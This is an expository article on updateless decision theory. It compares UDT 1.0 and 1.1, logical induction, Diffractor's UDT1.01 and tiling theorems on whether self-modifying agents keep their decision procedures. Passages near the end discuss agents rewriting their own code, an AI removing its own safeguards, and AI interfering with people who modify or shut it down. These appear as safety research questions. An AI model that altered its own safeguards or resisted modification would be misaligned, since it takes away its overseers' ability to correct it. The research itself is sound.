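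Logical induction tolerates early mistakes because it requires only that nobody can *easily* make a Dutch book against the agent, meaning with a betting scheme that is simple to describe and quick to compute. It uses this standard because the usual Dutch book argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent, which is hard to make precise when the agent's knowledge depends on how long it has been calculating.

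Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi, and asks for the $10 if the digit is odd. The agent initially assigns "odd" a probability of 0.95, for no good reason. It values paying at 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so it refuses. With a little thought, it would have lowered the probability to 1/2 and valued paying at $45. But an agent that always decides by its earliest beliefs would ignore the new estimate and still refuse.

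This example has only one observation, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both fail in it. They fail because they don't update. An agent that chooses a whole policy also has to finish all its planning before it starts. Demski and colleagues consider that unrealistic for a powerful agent, which will need to do new work when it meets a new situation. A UDT 1.0 agent can put off that work until it is in the situation, although it still evaluates its acts using the prior.

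In version A of their coin problem, a UDT 1.1 agent uses the sample flips to estimate the bias. They would like the agent to treat its later reasoning the same way, acting as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is to its advantage. Its poor early beliefs would then do less damage.

But the agent must judge from its prior whether acting this way benefits it. If its early beliefs wrongly imply that its act here has large effects in other branches, it will keep deferring to those beliefs. Demski and colleagues do not yet know what further conditions would make the agent reason as they want.

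One obstacle is defining what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. A policy can list a forecast as a definite item, but the results of thinking are harder to list, because what an agent knows includes both the statements it has accepted and how far it has worked out their consequences. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's full set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an act to every state of belief the agent might be in.

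Such a policy would be vast. There is also a technical difficulty with logical induction, because at any time the agent has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement describing its whole state of belief has to list all those probabilities, so it is longer than any statement the agent has considered. The agent therefore has no probability for being in that state, but UDT needs one to weigh what happens there against what happens elsewhere.

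In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for the probabilities of these very long statements, under which each revision of the agent's beliefs counts as ordinary updating on an observation. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about suppositions such as "I do *a* in this state of belief". Two further rules might help. One requires the expected values of two quantities to add up to the expected value of their sum. The other, which Martín Soto suggested, requires an agent that believes something about every number to believe it about each particular number, however long that number's description. Demski and colleagues conjecture that rules like these would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that learns by reasoning. They aren't satisfied with the version of UDT that Demski and Soto obtained in 2023.

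### Restricting the environments

Diffractor wanted to help Demski and Soto turn UDT into an algorithm. He asked how well an agent could do if it ruled out most environments and improved its policy until it reached a good one nearby, without trying to coordinate its choices at different decision points. The resulting method, UDT1.01, is closer to UDT 1.0 than to UDT 1.1.

The main restriction is local affineness. In a locally affine environment, the probability of each signal is a constant plus a separate contribution from each decision point. Each contribution is proportional to how likely the agent is to choose a given act there. Changing one act therefore has the same effect on a signal's probability whatever the agent does elsewhere.

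Omega's reward in version B of the coin problem is locally affine. The reward is not locally affine in the variant where Omega rewards only agents that would pay after every run of sample flips, because paying after one run doesn't affect the reward unless the agent would also pay after all the others.

The restriction makes environments much easier to describe. In the five-step problem, a description needs a constant and 31 contributions for each of the 31 decision points, which makes 992 numbers instead of 67 billion. Many environments outside the restricted class also behave almost like locally affine ones near a particular policy, just as a curve looks like its tangent near one point. Far from that policy, the approximation may give a signal a "probability" below 0 or above 1.

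Diffractor calls the size of a contribution an influence. When there are two acts and two signals, the influence of a decision point on a signal is how much the signal's probability changes if the agent switches acts there. An influence measure lists the influence of every decision point on one signal.

In a problem called XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $10,000. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending the predictor $100. If the predictor is perfect, an owner who would pay receives the letter 99% of the time and loses $199 on average. An owner who would refuse receives it 1% of the time and loses $100 on average, so refusing is better. The decision about paying has a very large influence, 0.98, on whether the letter comes.

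### Outgrowing the first plan

Influence measures also help decide how long an agent should keep acting on its early beliefs. Diffractor's rule of thumb is to compare the agent's probability of reaching its present situation with how much its act influences the start of the problem.

Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of reaching its situation, and its act there changes the probability of the first signal by two percentage points. If similar amounts are at stake at the start and in the agent's current situation, the act's ordinary consequences matter more. If the act changed the first signal's probability by 30 points, its effect at the start would matter more, and the agent would follow the plan it would have made at the start. A full calculation would add up the act's influence on every signal, giving less weight to signals in improbable situations.

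Local affineness limits how often the early plan can win. If every probability stays between 0 and 1, the influences on any one signal cannot add up to more than 1. Otherwise, a policy that raised the signal's probability at every decision point and one that lowered it at every point would give probabilities more than 1 apart. On average, the agent therefore meets fewer than one decision point whose influence on the first signal exceeds the probability of reaching it.

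The limit rules out an environment that rewards one policy and severely punishes any deviation, because such an environment would have a high influence at every decision point. If an agent's prior gives this environment enough weight, the agent may follow the prescribed policy forever. No evidence can lead it to deviate, because the punishment might occur in a branch it never sees.

Even in a locally affine environment, an agent might keep deferring to its early beliefs when it finds itself in a history it initially thought very improbable. Diffractor therefore considers the stronger requirement that the ratio of influence to probability, averaged over the steps of any history, approach zero. The agent would then defer to any one foolish early plan less and less often.

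### Climbing to a better policy

An agent can't always choose each act separately in a locally affine environment, because its utility may depend on several probabilities multiplied together. Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game. An agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability *p* that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is then:

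0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, for an expected utility of 9/16. Whether slightly raising the probability of fighting would help depends on how high it already is, even though the agent makes only one decision.

UDT1.01 starts from the agent's best guess about its own policy. It estimates how expected utility would change if the agent became slightly more likely to choose each act in its present situation. In the simplest version, the agent then performs the act with the highest estimate. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is below 1/4, and takes the safe reward if it thinks the chance is higher.

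Even this simple rule can produce a mixture, because the agent's beliefs about itself have to take the rule into account. The agent would fight if it predicted fighting too rarely and hold back if it predicted fighting too often. An agent that predicts itself well over many such decisions should therefore end up predicting a probability of fighting near 1/4, and fight about a quarter of the time, without tossing a coin. This requires that the monster can't work out each choice exactly. If it could, it would be prepared for every fight, and the agent would get at most 0.5.

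### Plannable and unplanned observations

The early posts in the series treat the agent's influences as known. A real agent would have to work them out, and the results would affect its choice. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent could have included it in its policy in advance, such as a particular run of red and green lights. Unplanned observations are other data that affect the agent's choice, mainly the results of its own calculations.

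An agent can plan for observations it had left out by making its policy larger, but the number of possible policies grows very quickly. Suppose each light came with the yes-or-no answer to some calculation. The agent would then have four possible observations at each step instead of two, so the five-step problem would have 341 decision points and about 4.5 × 10¹⁰² policies. To choose among them, the agent would also need to calculate how well they work, and those calculations would produce further unplanned observations, so it can never plan for everything.

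An agent may also do better by not choosing a whole policy in advance. In the umbrella example, the best act chosen without regard to the forecast is worth 6.6, while an agent that waits for the forecast can expect 7.8. A policy can achieve the same gain by specifying an act for each forecast, but it can't include a result that nobody foresaw. An agent that leaves some choices open can use such a result when it arrives.

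An agent that leaves choices open may lose the benefits of being predictable. Diffractor therefore requires that in every plannable situation the agent do at least as well as it would have done by committing itself to an act using only plannable information. An agent that meets this requirement never has reason to wish it had thought less, though some other way of using its unplanned observations might do better still. The agent in the demand game that simulates the human and settles for 1 violates the requirement if an earlier commitment to hold out would have got it 5.

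UDT1.01 tries to meet the requirement by using different beliefs for different effects of the same act.

| What the act affects | Example | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Taking an umbrella | Its present ones |
| The past, through a prediction | A driver rescues someone from the desert only if he expects payment in town | Its own from just before the driver decided |
| Another branch | Counterfactual mugging | Its own from just before it learned how the coin landed |

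In the last two cases, the agent uses the beliefs it had at the latest point when it could still have made a commitment but had not yet seen the commitment's effect. Any earlier, it would prefer to leave the decision to a later self that knows more, and any later, it would know what had happened and no longer see any reason to pay.

This rule would help the agent that began with a probability of 0.95 that the digit of pi was odd. If it had reasoned its way to 1/2 before calculating the digit, it would use 1/2 and pay Omega. It would benefit from its general reasoning about digits but ignore the particular digit that made paying unattractive.

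The agent can abandon a commitment when an act's ordinary consequences are so much larger than the earlier self imagined that they outweigh the benefits of keeping the earlier plan. UDT1.01 also includes a correction for cases where an early commitment has an effect that a later choice cannot match. For example, an opponent might read a signed contract but be too simple to predict what the agent would do without one.

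Diffractor reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, adding a little UDT1.01 to the agent's behaviour in any plannable situation helps at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm. Diffractor calls these assumptions "concerningly strong", and the method does not yet work with beliefs that come directly from a logical inductor. The proof also compares only small changes, so the method may still lead to a poor policy.

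### What the method gives up

For example, with the red and green buttons, an agent that expects to press red three-quarters of the time would do worse by becoming slightly more likely to press green on either try. It therefore moves towards red on both tries and ends up with $5, just as it would under UDT 1.0.

In Dai's problem with numbered copies, the result can fall between those of the two formulations. If both copies start with the same probability of choosing A and repeatedly adjust it in small steps, they will approach 1/2 and average $5 each, compared with $10 under UDT 1.1. If their starting probabilities differed even slightly, one copy would move towards A and the other towards B.

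Diffractor expects bad local optima to matter less in practice, because a realistic agent can adjust a huge number of probabilities and so has many possible routes to a better policy. It is encouraging that training neural networks by small improvements works well, even though no theorem guarantees the best result. But having many probabilities to adjust is not enough by itself. An agent stuck on two reds would stay stuck even if it also had a million unrelated decisions to make. More decisions help only if some of them let it change both presses without first losing money.

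The method also still requires a lot of computation. Diffractor reduces the work further by having the agent estimate an act's total effect on expected utility instead of its influence on every signal. But the number of estimates still grows in proportion to the number of decision points, which exceeds a million for two signals and 20 steps. Grouping similar situations might make the number manageable, though Diffractor does not know a principled way to do this.

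In December 2025, the Alignment Forum, a site closely linked to LessWrong, listed five of the ten planned parts. The eighth was to contain the full algorithm. It is unclear whether that part has appeared since, because LessWrong's page for *UDT1.01* contains only the earlier promise of "an algorithm in the eighth post".

### Instances with unequal resources

Vladimir Nesov had a more basic objection, that UDT 1.1 addresses two problems at once: getting an agent's instances to coordinate, and getting the agent to keep caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. He thought it was the wrong tool for coordination, and that its way of solving the second problem made that problem harder to understand.

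Nesov argued that coordination under UDT 1.1 works like cooperation between identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It relies on every instance doing the same calculation, but real instances may differ in computing power and so reach different answers. Designers can make them keep track of how much computing each one does. Nesov considered this a workaround, since the instances might be working on quite different problems and have no other reason to match their calculations.

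To test this with Dai's numbered copies, suppose AB pays each copy $10 and BA pays each $12. Both copies examine the policies in alphabetical order, but copy 2 has little time and stops at the first policy that pays anything, which is AB. Copy 1 examines all four and settles on BA. Both then choose B, copy 1 as its part of BA and copy 2 as its part of AB, so both get nothing. Copy 1 would have won $10 if it had stopped at AB too.

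Copy 1 could avoid the loss by working out where copy 2 would stop and choosing A. But it would then be predicting another agent with a different procedure and responding to it, instead of following the best policy it could find. Nesov thought instances should coordinate by predicting and responding in this way.

A simpler remedy is available if the agent can choose a policy before it is copied. It finds BA once, stores it as a table and gives the table to both copies, which only have to look up their own acts. Differences in computing power then don't matter as long as each copy can read the table. This is easy for 31 decision points, but with two signals and 40 steps the table would need about 1.1 trillion entries. Nesov's objection is therefore strongest when the agent can't prepare a complete policy and each instance has to do some of the computation itself, as is usually the case in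 long problems.

UDT1.01 doesn't fully avoid the objection either. Instances that have done different calculations may disagree about what their acts influence, and so work against each other. Using the beliefs of a self they have in common gives them the same starting point, but each still has to work out what follows from those beliefs.

Nesov suggested that instances should share only a fixed definition of their values. Their decision procedures could differ, and they would coordinate as unrelated agents do. He argued that we already know that agents much less alike than copies can cooperate. One reader thought this might be possible but did not see how anyone knew it. FairBot is some evidence for Nesov's view, since it can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself. But shared values do not guarantee a good result. For example, the two housemates with the spare key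 can both settle on the shed.

The shared values would also have to make sense in worlds with different physical laws, and to agents that did not know which laws applied to them. Each instance would also have to keep caring about all the other situations, or it would have no reason to coordinate with the instances there. Nesov thought either requirement was fairly easy to meet alone, but he did not know how to meet both and described himself as "utterly confused".

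## Which formulation would an agent keep if it could rewrite itself?

An agent that can edit its own code can replace the decision procedure its designers gave it. If a UDT 1.0 agent expects to choose badly later, it can rewrite itself to choose differently. Some theorists therefore judge a decision procedure by whether an agent using it would want to replace it.

### Tiling

A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. They divide an agent into moments, one for each decision, and an earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent might reject every small edit to its code but welcome a complete rewrite.

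In *Seeking collaborators*, a description of a research project on tiling, Demski calls a design "no good" in some sense if an agent with that design would rewrite itself so that it no longer fit the design. Most existing decision theories fail this test. A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week would rewrite itself today to take one box, so that the predictor would predict one-boxing.

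CDT agents do not rewrite themselves into updateless agents, though. Soares and Fallenstein consider blackmailers who will predict the agent's behavior from its original source code. The agent could rewrite itself now to refuse all their demands. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can alter its original code or predictions based on it, so it does not make the change and remains open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein argue that EDT agents are unstable for similar reasons.

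Demski and colleagues want tiling results partly for AI safety. A designer needs to know that an AI will not remove its own safeguards, and people need to know when they can trust an AI's decisions. An AI should also trust people enough not to interfere when they modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues also treat tiling as a general condition of rationality, and this is the use that bears on the choice between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1.

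Earlier work on tiling mostly concerned agents that act on proofs. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe two difficulties. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every S could prove every S, including false ones. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent, but they may put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

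Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues used this result to look for tiling theorems about UDT, and they knew of no earlier published ones. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

### Self-modifying acts

In this framework, a self-modifying act has an outward effect and also forces the agent to perform certain acts when it makes certain observations. In the example with the red and green buttons, one such act on the first try is "press green, and rewire myself to press green on the second try". Each self-modifying act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also make the same motions without changing the circuits.

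The effective policy is what a policy amounts to once all its modifications have taken effect. To find it, replace a self-modifying act with its twin, write the acts it forces into the policy, and repeat until no self-modifying acts remain. For example:

| | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Press green and rewire the second press to green | Press red |
| Effective policy | Press green and only pretend to rewire | Press green |

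This procedure must always end in one definite policy. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude problems in which the result depends on the order of the modifications, or in which modifications trigger one another endlessly. They also assume that every modification always works and cannot depend on the agent's current policy. A real agent would edit its source code and work out how its behaviour would change, but the framework deals directly with the behaviour.

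### Why a UDT 1.1 agent leaves itself alone

A world that fined every agent for leaving its code alone would give any agent a reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem needs some assumption that the world is fair. It is fair in this sense to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues call their first version Policy Fairness. Writing eff(π) for the effective policy of π, it requires that:

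if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π* = π₁] = E[u | π* = π₂]

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which contains no self-modifying acts and is therefore its own effective policy. Since the two policies have the same effective policy, Policy Fairness implies that they have the same expected utility. The agent can therefore do just as well without modifying itself.

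The theorem allows ties. A UDT 1.1 agent expects $10 from pressing green twice, and also $10 from pressing green once and rewiring itself to press green again. It needs a tie-breaking rule to be sure of leaving itself unchanged, though charging it one cent to rewire itself would also be enough.

Demski and colleagues find this result "not very satisfying". The agent chooses the whole policy in a single maximisation, so it has no separate later decision to trust. Even if the agent repeats the calculation on the second try, it does not have to reason about what another version of itself will do.

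### Trusting what one cannot predict

They want the theory to respect what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle in 2013. Under this principle, a tiling result has to allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its later self will do, because an agent that could already work out every act of a more capable successor would not need the successor. The agent has to base its trust on more general facts about how its later self decides.

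*Vingean reflection* points out that the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but were justified in believing it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. An agent reasoning about its successor can likewise use a general statement, such as "whatever it does will be the act with the highest expected utility", without listing particular acts.

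Reflective oracles do not help here. Demski explains in *Seeking collaborators* that they let a computation look ahead to the result of any computation, including itself. An agent with an oracle can trust its successor because it can foresee what the successor will do, and the principle is meant to exclude that situation.

Demski and colleagues find UDT 1.0 more promising because it considers one observation at a time and leaves the agent uncertain about its other acts. But this uncertainty can also make a UDT 1.0 agent want to rewrite itself.

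### Paying to bind the other instance

Suppose an agent facing the buttons can pay a fee, on the first try, to press green and force its second press to be green. The two presses then earn $10 before the fee. Without the modification, the value of the agent's best press depends on *q*, the probability it gives to pressing red on the other try. In the table, *q* is the same on both tries, and the agent does not treat one press as evidence about the other.

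| *q* | Best press without binding | Its value | Most the agent would pay to bind | What binding really gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | $10.00 | $0.00 | $0 |
| 0.25 | Green | $7.50 | $2.50 | $0 |
| 0.50 | Green | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| 0.75 | Red | $3.75 | $6.25 | $5 |
| 1 | Red | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5 |

At *q* = 0.75, the agent would press red twice and collect $5. It would pay up to $6.25 for a guarantee that it presses green twice, which could leave it with $3.75 instead of $5. At *q* = 0.25, it would press green twice without a guarantee, but would still pay up to $2.50 for one because it doesn't fully trust itself. This kind of agent would pay nothing only if it were certain of pressing green on the other try. A UDT 1.1 agent would also pay nothing, because "press green twice" is one of the policies it compares.

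Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 tiles under an assumption, Policy Coordination, that rules out such trouble. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then at every observation the agent values that policy's act at least as highly as its own. The assumption fails at *q* = 0.75, because pressing green twice is the better policy ($10 against $5) but the agent values a single green press at $2.50 and a single red press at $3.75.

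Theorem 2 is that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act if both Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. Suppose the agent did strictly prefer one at some observation, and so performed it. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's policy is just as good as the policy itself. Policy Coordination then implies that the agent values the effective policy's act at that observation at least as highly as the self-modifying one. The effective policy has no self-modifying acts, so this contradicts the agent's strict preference.

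Demski and colleagues think this proof relies too heavily on Policy Coordination. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it values good acts correctly, and nothing in its decision procedure explains why it would. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

### An agent that reasons about its own procedure

Theorem 3 replaces both assumptions with five others, most of which concern what the agent believes about how it decides.

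| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying act forces exactly one act, at a different observation, and the forced act is not itself self-modifying. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing an act is worth the same as performing the harmless twin and supposing that the agent performs the other act of its own accord. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it does whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that is. |
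| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the act UDT 1.0 selects at one observation also belongs to the best pair of acts for that observation and another. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent supposes that it will do its part of the best pair at the second observation, whatever that part is, it expects at least the value of the best pair. |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 again does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act. The button example illustrates the proof. On the first try, the agent considers pressing green and forcing its second press to be green.

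1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as pressing green now and supposing that the second press is green, which is $10.
2. That cannot be more than the value of the best pair of presses, which is also $10.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least $10 from its best press now if it supposes that its second press will be "whatever belongs to the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, it is certain that "whatever belongs to the best pair" is the same press as "whatever UDT 1.0 selects".
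5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is already certain that it will press whatever UDT 1.0 selects. Supposing this adds nothing, so its best press now is worth at least $10 without any modification.

Limited Self-Modification leaves only one forced act to consider. The agent never has to work out that its second press will be green, so the result fits the Vingean principle better than theorem 1 does.

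The theorem still excludes the trap. At *q* = 0.75, UDT 1.0 selects red on the second try, but the best pair contains green. An agent with that expectation can satisfy Action Coordination only if it is mistaken about its own calculation. Demski and colleagues accept that some assumption about coordination is unavoidable. Their improvement is to make the agent's trust depend partly on knowing its own procedure.

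An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, also requires the agent to be certain that learning its act at one observation would not change which act is best at another. No agent that understands the buttons can meet this condition, because the best button to press is the same color as the one pressed at the other observation. An agent facing the buttons can still satisfy Action Coordination, as long as it is certain that UDT 1.0 will select green.

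### Knowing how good the next choice will be

Relying on Joint Argmax is harder to justify than it looks. Suppose the agent has not finished its calculation and thinks there is a 90% chance that the second press, "whatever belongs to the best pair", will be green. Pressing green now is then worth 0.9 × $10 = $9. Forcing the second press to be green would raise that to $10, so the agent would pay up to $1 to do it.

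To avoid this, the agent must expect the unnamed act to be at least as valuable as the best act it could name. It must know exactly how good its choice will be, or overestimate it, even if it doesn't know which act it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that this is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

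The theorem also requires an agent that has expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework for this kind of self-reference that avoids contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues treat both weaknesses as part of the wider problem of computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of unfinished calculations.

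Limited Self-Modification is also a severe restriction, since an agent that replaced its whole decision procedure could change its acts at many observations at once. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction considerably. Some limit will probably remain for agents that learn, because an agent that permanently changes itself never gets to see all the consequences.

### Which result counts for more?

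UDT 1.1 is the better formulation if we judge only by whether an agent would keep it. A UDT 1.0 agent with a coordination problem has a reason to make itself more like a UDT 1.1 agent, and no UDT 1.1 agent has a reason to change in the other direction if Policy Fairness holds. This is the only assumption UDT 1.1 needs, and a version of it appears in both theorems about UDT 1.0. If comparing billions of policies used up money or time, a UDT 1.1 agent might prefer a procedure that used less, but Policy Fairness would not hold because the agent's payoff would depend on how it thinks and not just on what it does.

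Demski and colleagues nevertheless prefer UDT 1.0, partly because they think a powerful agent could not realistically do all its planning in advance. They also want to avoid suppositions about infinite policies. If there are infinitely many possible observations, an agent cannot write out its policy as a table, as UDT 1.1 seems to require. A UDT 1.0 agent only has to suppose taking one act at one observation.

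These are reasons to think UDT 1.0 is the better model of how a capable agent could come to trust itself, but they do not show that it makes better choices. The theorems about UDT 1.0 hold only where the agent does not have the problems that led Dai to revise it.

An agent that is content with its procedure can still do badly. In Dai's problem, an agent that is sure its two copies always choose differently expects $10 from either option. It therefore sees no reason to bind either copy, even though both may choose A and get nothing. Policy Coordination even holds for the four policies in this problem, because the agent gives every act the same value.

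### When a later decision has different correlations

The fairness assumptions are open to dispute. Before the theorems, Demski wrote that the stability of UDT was only a conjecture, and a commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* replied that it was probably false. The commenter drew on Finnveden's argument in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* about what an EDT agent would turn itself into. According to Finnveden, the successor would try to benefit the agents that the original agent was correlated with at the time of the change. It would not cooperate with other agents merely because its own decisions had become correlated with theirs.

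The same thing could happen to an updateless agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are again 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The agent will play tomorrow against a stranger, who is 90% likely to make the same choice as the agent if the agent chooses tomorrow. If the agent binds itself today, its choice is no evidence about the stranger's, and the stranger is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

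If the agent does not bind itself, it will cooperate tomorrow, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Binding itself today to defect has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so it prefers to bind itself. Defecting tomorrow without being bound has an expected utility of only 1.2, so two policies with the same outward behaviour have different expected utilities. This violates Policy Fairness, so theorem 1 no longer applies to UDT 1.1, just as theorem 3 does not apply to UDT 1.0.

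Demski answered that every tiling argument depends on assumptions, so the question is when tiling holds. In his view, an early self-modification and a later decision differ in how the agent reaches its policy, which makes no difference in a fair world. The commenter agreed that assuming a fair world would defeat the counterexample, but considered this a big assumption. A person deciding how to program an AI probably decides much as other people would, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later, with a computer the size of Jupiter, probably decides more like other superintelligences.

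Demski treats these assumptions as sanity checks. If UDT stops tiling without them but the agent still chooses a sensible successor, he would count that as a success. The agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma arguably chooses a sensible successor, since binding itself is the better choice by its own prior.

### Later work

An unreviewed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the most demanding assumption of theorem 3. It lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by ε. This error enters the proof at only one step and does not grow afterwards, so the agent prefers a self-modifying act by at most ε. In the example with the 90% probability, ε would be $1. The manuscript also argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results.

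The proof still needs a way to handle coordination, and the manuscript offers three. The first is to assume that the agent's act at one observation is not evidence about its act at the other, and that one act is best whatever the agent does elsewhere. The second keeps only a weaker form of the condition that one act is best, but the agent may then settle on a policy that isn't the best overall. Neither applies to the buttons, because the best press depends on the other press. The third is for the agent to keep trying every combination of acts, but less and less often, which is impossible if it faces the problem only once.

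It is also doubtful how far this result applies to UDT 1.0, because the learning agent estimates the value of each pair of acts and performs the pair with the highest estimate. With two observations, that is close to choosing a whole policy.

*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* questions whether designers should want an agent to tile from the start. It grants that a capable agent would rewrite itself to stop updating, but only for future decisions. The agent would have no strong reason to disregard what it already knows. Suppose Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega offers the agent $10. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $1,000, as promised, provided the agent would have refused the $10 after tails. An agent that hears about the offer in advance wants to commit to refusing the $10. An agent that hears about it only after learning that the coin landed tails seems to do best by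 taking the money.

A UDT agent that starts with a very broad prior would make sacrifices for possible worlds that its designers know aren't real. The essay therefore recommends that agents keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. Until then, designers could deny them the means to modify themselves, or try to build them so that they don't want to. Such an agent might fail the tiling test at first, but the essay doesn't consider this a serious fault. The argument applies equally to UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 because it concerns which prior an agent should use, not whether it chooses acts or policies.

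Demski has since turned to agents that do update. In *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, he writes that he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now studies when one logical inductor, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another that represents the progress of AI.
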